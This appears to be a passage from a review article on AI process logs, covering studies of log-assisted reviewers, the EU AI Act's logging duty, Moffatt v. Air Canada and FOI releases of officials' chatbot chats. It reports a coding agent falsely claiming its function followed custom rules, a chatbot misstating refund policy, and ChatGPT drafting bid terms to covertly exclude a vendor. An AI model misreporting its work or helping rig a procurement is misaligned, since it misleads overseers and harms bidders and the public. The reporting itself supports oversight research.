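With the logs, the manager sends back fewer reports but is no better at telling sound ones from flawed ones. They miss 10 more flawed reports and send back 13 fewer sound ones. Correct verdicts rise only from 160 to 163 out of 200, so accuracy alone would not show this change.

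### Longer accounts, more rejections

The models shifted in the opposite direction. They caught nearly every flawed recommendation whatever the account, but the longer accounts led them to reject more sound ones. These are the combined results for the five models when the excerpts had no labels:

| Account | Flawed work rejected | Sound work rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
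| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| False verification | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

In this experiment, a confident account didn't talk the models into accepting bad work, which many people worry about. In 98.1% of the cases where the models rejected a flawed recommendation, they named the criterion it broke, so they weren't just rejecting everything.

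Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts changed the models' criterion but not their sensitivity. The increase in wrongful rejections is clear, but the claim about sensitivity is less certain because it depends on a few misses. Each row includes about 285 judgments of flawed work, and the models missed four flawed recommendations with no account and none with the detailed one. If they had missed four in both cases, sensitivity would have fallen to about 1.9 with the detailed account. Harder errors would make a better test, because reviewers would miss enough of them to reveal a change in sensitivity.

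The models also differed a great deal. This table gives the share of sound recommendations they rejected, first with no account and then with the false-verification account:

| Model | Excerpts without labels | Excerpts with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| The two Claude models | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | No clear rise |

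The increases for the Claude models are small enough to be due to chance. Qwen was the most suspicious model, and it was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected sound work and 94.9 when it accepted it.

Two model judges classified the reasons for all 934 wrongful rejections, and agreed well with two people who read a sample of 103. When the excerpts had no labels, about 60% of the reasons were that the reviewer couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. That complaint is fair, since the reviewer was instructed to check the evidence, and it disappeared once the excerpts had labels. It is more worrying that in about half of the remaining rejections, the reviewer objected because no excerpt confirmed one of the criteria, although none contradicted it.

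Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to the accounts' claims of checking rather than to their length. Their evidence is weak, because the detailed account is both longer and more assertive than the concise one. The false-verification account caused no more rejections than the detailed one, but it is only one step longer. Testing an equally long account with no claims of checking would help show which one causes the effect.

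They acknowledge that they tested a single subject with simple errors, and that an account might still lead a reviewer to miss an error if the evidence of that error were harder to see. They also tested only five models, too few to show why some resisted the effect. They recommend labelling the evidence, shortening or removing the account before the reviewer sees it, and tracking wrongful rejections separately from accuracy. By their figures, adding a detailed account to 1,000 unlabelled recommendations, half of them flawed, would prevent seven missed errors and cause 105 more wrongful rejections. This would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least 15 times as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

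### Model reviewers with real coding logs

A real session log contains test results and failed attempts as well as claims, so it could improve a reviewer's sensitivity. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 339 pieces of code that three AI agents had written for 113 tasks. A model had compared the code with hidden reference solutions and listed 882 problems. Two review tools, both running GPT-5.6 Sol, then searched the code for problems, both with and without the agents' logs.

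With the code alone, the reviewers found 23.0% of the listed problems on average. Access to the full log raised this to 25.9% but helped in only four of the six combinations of agent and review tool. The reviewers opened only about 10% of the log text. They did better when they received only the written messages (29.0%) or when they first turned the log into a list of questions linked to particular events (30.4%).

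In one case, the coding agent wrote that its new function would still follow any custom rules a developer had set up for converting data. The reviewer tested this and found that the function ignored those rules. The agent's false statement was useful because it gave the reviewer a claim to check.

Reviewers with the messages probably didn't find more problems just by objecting more often. Across the six combinations, they made 1,890 comments and found 545 listed problems, while reviewers with only the code made 1,945 comments and found 428. However, Luo and colleagues didn't measure false alarms.

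A bigger problem with the comparison is that the logs included the user's original request, which reviewers with only the code never saw. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowing what the code was supposed to do. A third group with the code and the request, but not the rest of the log, would have shown how much.

### People checking an agent's answer

The experiments with people are much smaller, and the main ones compare different ways of showing a log rather than testing the effect of having one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that looks things up on the web. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

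In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study tested three ways of summarizing the log. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so some of this gap may reflect differences in task difficulty. But several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes that process especially prominent.

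In the third study, new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary log for four and, for the other four, an improved display with a checklist, highlights and links. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary log and 77.1% with the improved display, a difference of two verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct verdicts were on right answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the improved display and 3.64 with the ordinary log. With only 24 wrong answers per display, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in catching errors.

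*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Its 14 participants checked eight answers from a web agent, half of them wrong, and corrected them if necessary. For four of the answers, they had the full log and links to its sources. For the other four, they also had working copies of the pages the agent had relied on, with the relevant parts highlighted. They submitted the right answer 75.0% of the time without the copies and 82.1% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their average confidence rose significantly, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Participants who got the right answer took an average of 168 seconds without the copies and 130 with them.

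People may check less carefully at work than in a study. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who said they oversee agents by spot-checking and using rules of thumb.

These participants mostly erred by accepting too much. In Grunde-McLaughlin's third study, they accepted nearly half of the wrong answers and rejected very few sound ones, while the models in the restaurant experiment mostly erred by rejecting too much. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but it would be risky to assume that a detailed record makes people more suspicious just because it made some models more suspicious.

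### Telling people how the work was made

Two experiments kept the work the same and changed what people knew about its origin, though neither used a full record. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed human-written code. Some sections had a label that said an AI had generated them and gave the supposed prompt. Eye tracking showed that participants spent longer on a section when it had the label, up to 15 seconds or 60% more for the most complex one, but their eye movements suggested that they didn't read the labelled sections more closely.

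Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, either to check that the code did what someone had asked for or to understand the code's purpose. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the code but did not measure whether participants found them, so it isn't clear whether the extra time or the prompt helped participants find faults.

*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports the larger experiment, in which 786 online raters each rated six short essays or stories. The researchers told 406 of the raters whether and how the writer had used ChatGPT. This information lowered the average quality rating when ChatGPT had written the first draft, but made no significant difference when the writer had worked without AI. It also often increased disagreement among raters about the same text, and raters who were confident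 in their own writing tended to mark AI-assisted work down more.

This is good evidence that people judge identical work differently when they know how it was made. It is harder to tell whether they judged it more accurately, because essay quality has no known correct answer that Li and colleagues could use to calculate sensitivity. The raters also read a short description of the AI's role rather than a log. A full log might have softened their view by showing how much the writer had contributed, or it might have made their view harsher. *Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) warns that transparency tools designed for auditing may invite undue scrutiny.

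### The missing experiment with teachers and managers

Studies of process records for teachers have mostly measured whether people like them. *Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing platform that produces a signed certificate with a replay of the writing and a log of AI use. Thirty people acting as verifiers gave it an average of 4.36 out of 5 for fairness and trust. Revision History (2026) surveyed 13 teachers before and after they used its tool for eight weeks, and reports that they trusted their students' writing more afterward. Neither study tested whether the reviewers' verdicts were right. Greater trust would be a good result if the students were honest, but the teachers might just have become less likely to object.

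*Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a more direct test. Reviewers will see the changed code alone, the agent's raw log, or a short summary in which each item points to a step in the log. The main measure will be how often they approve incorrect changes. Rejections of correct changes deserve equal attention, because a reviewer who rejected everything would score perfectly on the main measure.

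No experiment seems to have yet given teachers, managers or judges the same work with and without a real process record and compared their verdicts with a known answer. Such an experiment could use the library paragraph. Half of the managers would get a version in which the 12 per cent figure is correct, and half a version in which it is wrong. Half of each group would also get the officer's conversation with the chatbot. Managers who read the conversation might question the figure more often in both versions, since nobody had checked it. The experiment should record whether they reject the figure or ask for its source, because asking would be sensible even if the figure is right.

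## The EU AI Act's logging duty and a proposed list of events to record

From December 2027, European law will require process records for some uses of AI. The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires "high-risk" AI systems to log events automatically and requires people to oversee them. These duties are separate, so a company could meet the logging requirement even if nobody oversaw the system.

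Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as filtering job applications, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Neither annex covers a chatbot used to draft a paragraph about library loans. A provider can argue that an Annex III system isn't high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions. A provider can't make this argument if the system profiles people, as tools that rank job applicants usually do.

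Some companies may not know that they have such a system. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes asking the people in a room to name every AI system in use. They name the obvious three or four, and then someone from human resources mentions a pilot of a screening tool.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work.

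| Article | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | The design lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

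The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring after the sale, and supporting the deployer's monitoring during use. The article sets no format and, for most systems, lists no fields.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. A provider can meet these requirements through good design even if the deployer's staff never use these abilities.

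Companies must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A rejected job applicant who complains in the seventh month could still find that the log no longer exists. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

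### Later dates and unfinished standards

The duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems on 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates in an amendment that took effect six days before the Annex III duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security also gives that earlier date, as do most guides from before that summer.

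Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring tool without proper logs in November 2027 and keep using it for years. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendment gives the lack of finished standards as one reason for the delay. The two most important drafts for logging are the European prEN 18229-1, which covers logging and human oversight, and the international ISO/IEC 24970, which covers only AI system logging. Help Net Security reported in spring 2026 that neither was complete. ISO/IEC 24970 entered its final draft ballot on 28 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*. A company that follows a European standard the Commission has formally accepted is legally presumed to comply, but following an international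 standard doesn't by itself give it that presumption. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on the articles in the table, except Article 19.

The logging duty was delayed, but since 2 August 2026 Article 86 has given people affected by certain high-risk AI decisions a right to an explanation. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the logs that could support an explanation won't be compulsory until December 2027. It isn't obvious how the right works in the meantime, since the amendment also postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

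### Six kinds of event that ordinary logs leave out

System logs usually contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that this isn't enough to comply with Article 12 when people and a high-risk system work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises rather than from a single bad output. The paper calls the missing information the "interaction-trace gap" and proposes six kinds of event to record.

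The paper illustrates its list with an invented hiring workflow. In a simpler example, a company uses an AI tool to screen 200 applications for a payroll job. The hiring manager, Omar, leaves the first selection to a recruiter, Lena. The tool ranks the applications and drafts rejection emails for the lowest 180. Lena clicks "approve" 40 seconds later and the emails go out. One goes to Mr Novak, who has run payrolls for nine years. The tool ranked him low because it read only the first page of his CV.

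An ordinary log would contain the 200 files, the scores, the model version and the time of Lena's click, with no errors. The six items would add the following:

| Item | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of authority | Who hands a decision to whom, or to what | Omar hands the selection to Lena, who lets the tool choose the 180 |
| Declared and observed role | What the system is supposed to do and what it does in practice | The instructions describe the tool as an aid, but Lena has accepted its last 900 rejections |
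| Oversight checkpoint | A point where a person can step in, and what they do there | Lena has the list on screen for 40 seconds and opens no applications |
| Repair episode | How someone notices and corrects a mistake | Mr Novak complains, and Lena restores his application but doesn't check the other 179 |
| Grounding signal | The evidence behind an output | The tool's comment "no payroll experience" refers only to page one of the CV |
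| Final decision ownership | Who is responsible for the result | The form names Omar, who thinks that Lena read the applications |

The oversight checkpoint is probably the most useful of the six. In a sample essay, ComplexDiscovery points out that if a company logs only the approver's name and the time of approval, it can't later prove how long that person looked. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds a similar weakness in the records of AI agents, where checkpoints appear without timing and it isn't clear whether the reviewer was independent. If Lena's log showed a 40-second review and no opened files, Omar would have good reason to think she hadn't checked the rejections.

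Article 12 requires automatic logging, which is harder for some of the other items. Software can record that Lena changed a setting, but not that Omar asked her in the corridor to take over. It can count 900 accepted rejections, but the count is as ambiguous as the security analysts' reuse of drafts, because the tool may have been right all 900 times. To find repair episodes in conversations, a model would have to recognise when someone is correcting a mistake, and SWE-chat's model judge was much less reliable than people at a similar task.

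A name in the ownership field may also provide little information, as when Kainan and Hershman list the same developer as both owner and reviewer of a commit. The company's form names Omar, who was on a beach when the emails went out. A log with all six items would need to show that he had accepted responsibility and what he knew when he accepted it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The ICML paper also applies its list to a real dispute. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling, but linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia.

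Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. As ComplexDiscovery notes, the tribunal declined to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity. In February 2024, the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

Several of the six items fit the case well. A grounding signal would show whether the chatbot had taken its answer from the linked page, an older policy or no source. A record of its declared and observed role could show that a tool meant to direct customers to information was in practice telling them what the airline would pay. There was also a partial repair, when an Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot, but this didn't get Moffatt his money.

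Still, the case is weak evidence that companies need the longer list. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the contradictory page was public, so nobody needed an interaction log to establish what the airline had told him. An ordinary log of outputs would also have included the chatbot's answer. The dispute over ownership was a legal one, and the tribunal settled it without needing a log entry. The six items would have been more useful to the airline, which had reason to find out why the chatbot gave that answer and whether it had misled other customers.

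The case also doesn't directly involve Article 12, because it is Canadian and answering questions about fares isn't one of the high-risk uses in Annex III.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) proposes a format that records which systems contributed to a decision and how their outputs fit together. The ICML list has no separate item for this. In this respect, the proposed format might better suit the Air Canada case, where the airline's chatbot and fares page gave incompatible answers to the same question. Separate logs of each might not have revealed the conflict.

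### A narrower reading of Article 12

A lawyer for the company that makes Lena's screening tool could reply that Article 12 doesn't require the six items. The article requires traceability of "the functioning of a high-risk AI system", which doesn't include Omar's conversation in the corridor, and its three purposes concern the system's risks and operation.

The lawyer's best argument comes from the third paragraph, which sets minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems. These systems identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces in camera footage against a database. Their logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Recording the verifiers' names has an obvious purpose, because Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match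 separately before anyone acts on it. The legislators did not require names in the logs of hiring tools, although they could have.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes detailed requirements for recording an agent's permissions. It acknowledges that no regulation mandates them, but states that they may help a provider demonstrate compliance.

But the minimum for biometric systems doesn't imply that a hiring tool's log may leave out everything people do. The log must include events relevant to identifying a risk, and the approval of 180 rejections in 40 seconds could well be one of them. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. Lena's click, the time she spent and the files she opened are all events in the software, so it is reasonable to read Article 12 as covering them,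 but much harder to read it as covering Omar's beliefs about who had read the applications.

No court has decided this because the article doesn't apply yet. Until a court or the Commission's guidelines settle it, the six items are better understood as a design for useful logs than as a statement of what the law requires.

Automated compliance tools may make the law look stricter than it is. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes an AI system that searches for gaps in a company's compliance with the Act. One of its checks treats an operator's ID as a mandatory log field, although Article 12 doesn't require this for most systems. The system also checks separately that overseers can disregard, override and reverse outputs, although the Act joins the three with "or". Following both checks would probably improve a company's records, but a regulator couldn't fine a company merely for failing them.

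### A log that meets the duty but leaves the question open

A company that satisfies the narrow reading may still be unable to show that anyone could have stopped the rejections. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) examines what a record must contain to support such a finding. It considers only yes-or-no questions about particular events, not broader judgements such as whether a system is fair.

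In his definition, a record E answers a question D if there is a procedure f that always gets the right answer from the record:

f(E) = the true answer to D, in every case the question covers

If two different situations could leave the same record but have different answers, no such procedure exists, as with Zhao and colleagues' fourth email.

Suppose the tool's log contains the entry "09:16:40, rejections approved, action permitted". This entry doesn't show whether a person with authority could intervene at that point. The emails may have waited for Lena's click, and she may have had the authority to cancel them. Or company policy may have let only the personnel director overturn the tool's ranking, and Lena's click just confirmed that she had received the list.

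Janssen concludes that the record needs two things. It has to show which legal category an event belongs to, which he calls typing, and it has to show the relation that the answer depends on, such as who had authority at the time. He applies this to four questions:

| Question | What a basic log shows | What it would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | Something was sent | The type of data and whether the channel led outside |
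| Could a person intervene? | The action took place | Who had authority, and how long they had to use it |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file |
| Was delegated authority valid when used? | The agent used the authority | When it was granted or revoked, and what it covered |

To illustrate the information barrier, Janssen imagines a company with two agents. One is allowed to read confidential files about a planned deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The barrier is breached only if information from the files reaches a message. W3C's provenance model could record that link, but it doesn't classify the files as confidential, so by his test it supplies only half of what is missing.

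He doesn't claim that Article 12 requires such records. He argues that a log can satisfy at least part of the recording duty and still be useless as evidence that effective oversight was possible under Article 14. Signing the log or adding more entries of the same kind wouldn't help.

The argument is sound but partly true by definition, because Janssen defines a basic log as one that lacks this information. Real logs may contain some of it. The information has to exist somewhere, but investigators can also look for it outside the log, by reading the company's policy or asking Lena whether she was allowed to cancel the emails. Janssen acknowledges that his criterion would be trivial if ordinary records already met it, and that a record can meet it and still be false or incomplete.

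He proposes an experiment to help settle this. Three panels of experts would answer questions about the same cases. One panel would get only the log, another would also get the provenance, and the third would get both the legal categories and the relations. If the first panel answered as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial. He has not reported any results.

Questions about cause are harder still, and they matter to someone like Mr Novak, who wants an explanation. Mahale simulated a four-step process in which a retrieval step supplies information to a later action. Two reasonable methods for identifying the responsible step disagreed in 52 of 60 runs. One always chose the final action, because it made the outcome inevitable, while the other chose the retrieval, because the action had used its information. In Mr Novak's case, the first choice corresponds to the step that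 put him in the bottom 180, and the second to the step that read only half of his CV. Both answers are defensible, so anyone explaining the outcome should say which question they are answering.

### A start-up that installed a logging system

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) gives a rare account of the burden of logging in practice. The two studied a start-up that makes training and support software for industrial work and has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products aren't high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare in case future ones were. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer, which gave him unusual access but also a professional stake in the project's success. Papakyriakopoulos had no connection with the company.

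In November 2025, eight employees spent 90 minutes going through 14 requirements that the researchers had drawn from the Act. They considered logging hard work but worthwhile, because it would also help them find bugs. They were much less enthusiastic about formal risk management and technical documentation, which they thought mainly served auditors.

Two developers then spent about 32 person-hours over two working days installing Langfuse, an open-source tool that records an AI model's inputs and outputs. They ran into a configuration problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer's deadline was close. That is a lot of time for such a small team, but very little compared with the possible fines. The tool was also useful soon after it was installed. One engineer said that customers' error reports had often been incomplete, whereas now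 "we can trace exactly what happened".

But the logs identify only the customer organisation, not the person using the software. The part of Article 12 that requires the names of people who verify results covers only remote biometric identification, so this is not strictly a gap under that rule, although Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos describe it as one.

The gap would matter in a dispute about oversight. Suppose a factory has trained one of its 12 supervisors to oversee a high-risk version of the software. The log could show that someone at the factory accepted an output, but not whether it was the trained supervisor. The factory might be able to find out from its own login records, if it still had them.

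The start-up's team also concluded that its product already met the human oversight requirement. Users review the AI's output, and the software takes no autonomous actions. The first step on the team's list was to document this with screenshots and workflow diagrams. These are suitable evidence for Article 14, which is about design, but a screenshot of a review page doesn't show that anyone has used the page to reject any output.

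To identify individuals, the company would have to change how its software handles logins and logs, and Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos warn that this could conflict with data privacy. An employer whose logs named each user could see whether the trained supervisor approved an output and how long they looked at it, but could also time the work of everyone else on the shift.

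## Officials' chatbot conversations released under public-records law

Public-records and freedom-of-information (FOI) laws let anyone ask a government body for records it holds. Since 2025, journalists have used these laws to obtain officials' conversations with chatbots. Outsiders choose what to ask for, so a release can reveal conduct that nobody inside the organisation had thought to check.

### Two cities in Washington State

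Nate Sanford, a reporter for the public broadcasters KNKX and Cascade PBS, asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington State for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. Sanford explains in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) that his stories focus on Bellingham and Everett because those cities replied fastest and most fully, not because they used AI more than others.

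Most of the logs show staff doing mundane tasks, such as debugging code or formatting spreadsheets. But the logs also contain the prompts behind documents that carried no sign of AI use. The third and fourth examples below come from Sanford's second article, *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (2025).

| Finished document | What the log added | How officials replied |
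|---|---|---|
| Bellingham mayor's letter supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation | An assistant had ChatGPT write it; about half the final sentences matched the output fully or partly | Mayor Kim Lund said she reads such drafts "top to bottom" |
| Everett mayor's letter urging a congressman to back a drone bill | ChatGPT wrote all of it from a three-sentence prompt | Mayor Cassie Franklin couldn't remember whether staff had told her, but was comfortable with it |
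| Bellingham's reply to a resident's complaint about unploughed snow | Staff added four words to ChatGPT's text | Lund called this a permitted use in which staff still apply judgement |
| Bellingham's draft AI policy | Seven of its ten guiding principles appear partly copied from ChatGPT | The IT director said staff had vetted the output |

The resident, Bre Garcia, had found the reply dismissive before she knew ChatGPT had been used to write it. The log shows that the staff member told ChatGPT to acknowledge her concerns and say that crews had been out ploughing, so the staff member supplied the main point. It doesn't show whether anyone checked that a plough had reached her street.

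The logs also contain good evidence of oversight. When ChatGPT summarised 29 public comments on Everett's development plan as mostly expressing concern about rapid growth, a staff member who had read them replied that the overall tone was supportive of more housing. Other employees caught an invented state law and made-up passenger figures for Bellingham's airport. The published documents show none of this checking, and a reader who learned only that ChatGPT had helped with the plan might have assumed that nobody had checked it.

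A log can also make the AI's role look larger than it was. ChatGPT wrote a speech for Everett's mayor to give at a transport meeting, but video shows that the speech she gave was only vaguely similar.

### The contract requirements in Bellingham

The most serious finding concerns a contract for utility billing software. According to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026), city staff had watched demonstrations and preferred VertexOne to its rival Origin SmartCity. The purchasing manager said the city still had to invite competing bids, so the employee in charge drafted the requirements with ChatGPT's help.

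The employee asked ChatGPT for requirements that would "favor" VertexOne. It suggested five without objecting, and two appear word for word in the final document. The employee later asked it to tailor another requirement to "exclude" Origin "without explicitly saying so". Again without objecting, ChatGPT produced a ban on software that depends on a third-party platform, which also went into the document unchanged.

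The employee then sat on the committee that scored the bids. VertexOne won by 275 points to 190, although its proposal would cost about $2.5 million over five years, compared with $1.45 million for Origin's.

The purpose of Bellingham's ban on third-party platforms was written in the prompt, but to a bidder the ban would have looked like an ordinary technical condition. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud, told KNKX that it is usually hard to prove someone wrote a requirement to favour one company, and that such cases tend to need a whistleblower.

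But the prompt doesn't show that the requirements decided the contract. Staff already preferred VertexOne, and Origin could still bid, and came second out of 13. The records contain no sign that the employee had a financial interest. Lund said there was "more context than what's available at face value" and that using AI to get around purchasing rules was unacceptable. The city appointed an independent investigator and expected a result in early 2026, but no findings appear to be public.

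The indicators from the earlier cases would have been of little use here. At least 16 of the 350 requirements (under 5%) matched ChatGPT's wording exactly, including the sentence meant to exclude a competitor. A score for human direction might have been high, because the employee knew what they wanted.

### A UK minister's seven questions

In January 2025, someone asked the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The department refused in *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) because the history mixed official and personal conversations, and the law covered only the official ones. Separating them in the full data export would have cost more than the legal limit of £600, which corresponds to 24 hours of work.

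The department suggested asking instead for a plain-text copy of the prompts and responses from Kyle's use of ChatGPT in his official role. A request in those words arrived the same day, and a month later the department released *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). It contains seven questions and their answers. Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, which of them had the most listeners, and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. He also asked twice what digital inclusion means, and requested simple explanations of antimatter and "quantum".

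The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice* credits *New Scientist* magazine with obtaining the records. The headline overstates the records a little, because only the question about small businesses comes close to policy, and the release doesn't show what Kyle did with the answer. There is no finished document to compare the answer with, and the questions are undated. A government spokesperson said Kyle's use of ChatGPT did not replace the advice he routinely received from officials.

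Nobody outside the department can check how it separated official questions from personal ones. The exact wording of a request also affects what is released. When someone asked for ministers' ChatGPT conversations on government email accounts between December 2024 and mid-March 2025, the department replied in *ChatGPT history of ministers using government emails* (2025) that it held none, but directed the requester to the earlier release. Kyle's questions were presumably asked on another kind of account or at an earlier date.

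### A complete export from Georgia

Most public bodies release far less than Bellingham did. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes more than 150 requests to over 120 US local governments for conversations used in drafting laws. Some refused, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Only Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, released his whole chat history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

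On 23 December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules for data centres and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the resulting ordinance, including the standards for water and noise. The council passed it 3–0 less than three months after Spell's request. Before the vote, one member praised the work and said they didn't know who had put it together. Spell told Transformer that the chatbot takes over routine work and gives him more time to manage construction projects in the field.

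Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) takes its title from another of Spell's prompts and reports that the city had passed the ordinance without a public hearing. The prompt shows that Spell was concerned about how an email would sound, but it doesn't prove that the city broke the law.

Unlike Kyle's seven questions, a complete export lets a reader see the conversations before and after a striking prompt, but it still covers only one account.

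### Whether the conversation still exists

Sanford's requests returned nothing from elected officials. Lund told him she had used ChatGPT and Claude as mayor without logging in, so the services hadn't saved her chats. She considered that work "transitory", meaning the city didn't have to keep it for long, and said she now makes sure to log in. JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide*, a legal note for Washington's ports, recommends designated accounts that save chats. It warns that a records officer may be unable to search conversations spread across employees' own accounts.

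An organisation's settings can delete a conversation even if the employee was logged in. In King County, which includes Seattle, Microsoft's Copilot Chat keeps conversations for 30 days, whereas the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs. King County's *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026) explains that the 30-day limit is based on the assumption that most chats are transitory. Staff must save the others themselves. They can copy each prompt and reply into another document or export the replies to Word, but exporting takes more steps and leaves out the prompts.

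How long they must keep a chat depends on what it was for:

- six years for developing policies, budgets and contracts
- three years for dealing with complaints from the public
- two years for developing media releases
- no minimum for brainstorming, or for drafting and editing

These categories overlap. A King County employee who used Copilot to write contract requirements could file the chat under contracts or decide that it was just drafting. If the prompts were as embarrassing as those in Bellingham, the employee making that decision would have the most reason to want them gone, and they would be lost if the employee did nothing for 30 days.

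### What records authorities require

The county's guidance follows the state's. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) says that both prompts and replies are public records if they relate to public business. Its companion sheet, *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024), calls storing everything "a strategy for chaos" and advises against it.

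The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates FOI, takes a similar view. Its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* tells public authorities that the law covers prompts and replies written for work. An authority that receives a relevant request must search any past conversations the chatbot has kept. An AI's answer isn't exempt merely because it is wrong.

US federal guidance from August 2026 is narrower. Under the National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using an AI tool doesn't by itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends partly on whether staff relied on it in a decision, shared it or saved it in an agency system. Text stored only on ChatGPT's or Claude's servers may not count. If a chat is a record but was only a step towards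 another document, the agency may be able to destroy it as soon as it has produced that document.

If a federal employee had written the Bellingham prompts, the requirement that ended up in the bid documents would be a record. The instruction to exclude Origin might not be one if the employee never shared it or saved it in an agency system, although someone could argue that it was a record because it shaped an official decision. NARA gives a related example in which an agency's log of an employee's AI use becomes a record once the security department captures it for an investigation, by which point someone must already have become suspicious.

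Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies shield their decisions from oversight if they create no records of their AI use. Dille (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* that two senior House Democrats are pressing for records of the president's AI use.

### Grounds for refusal

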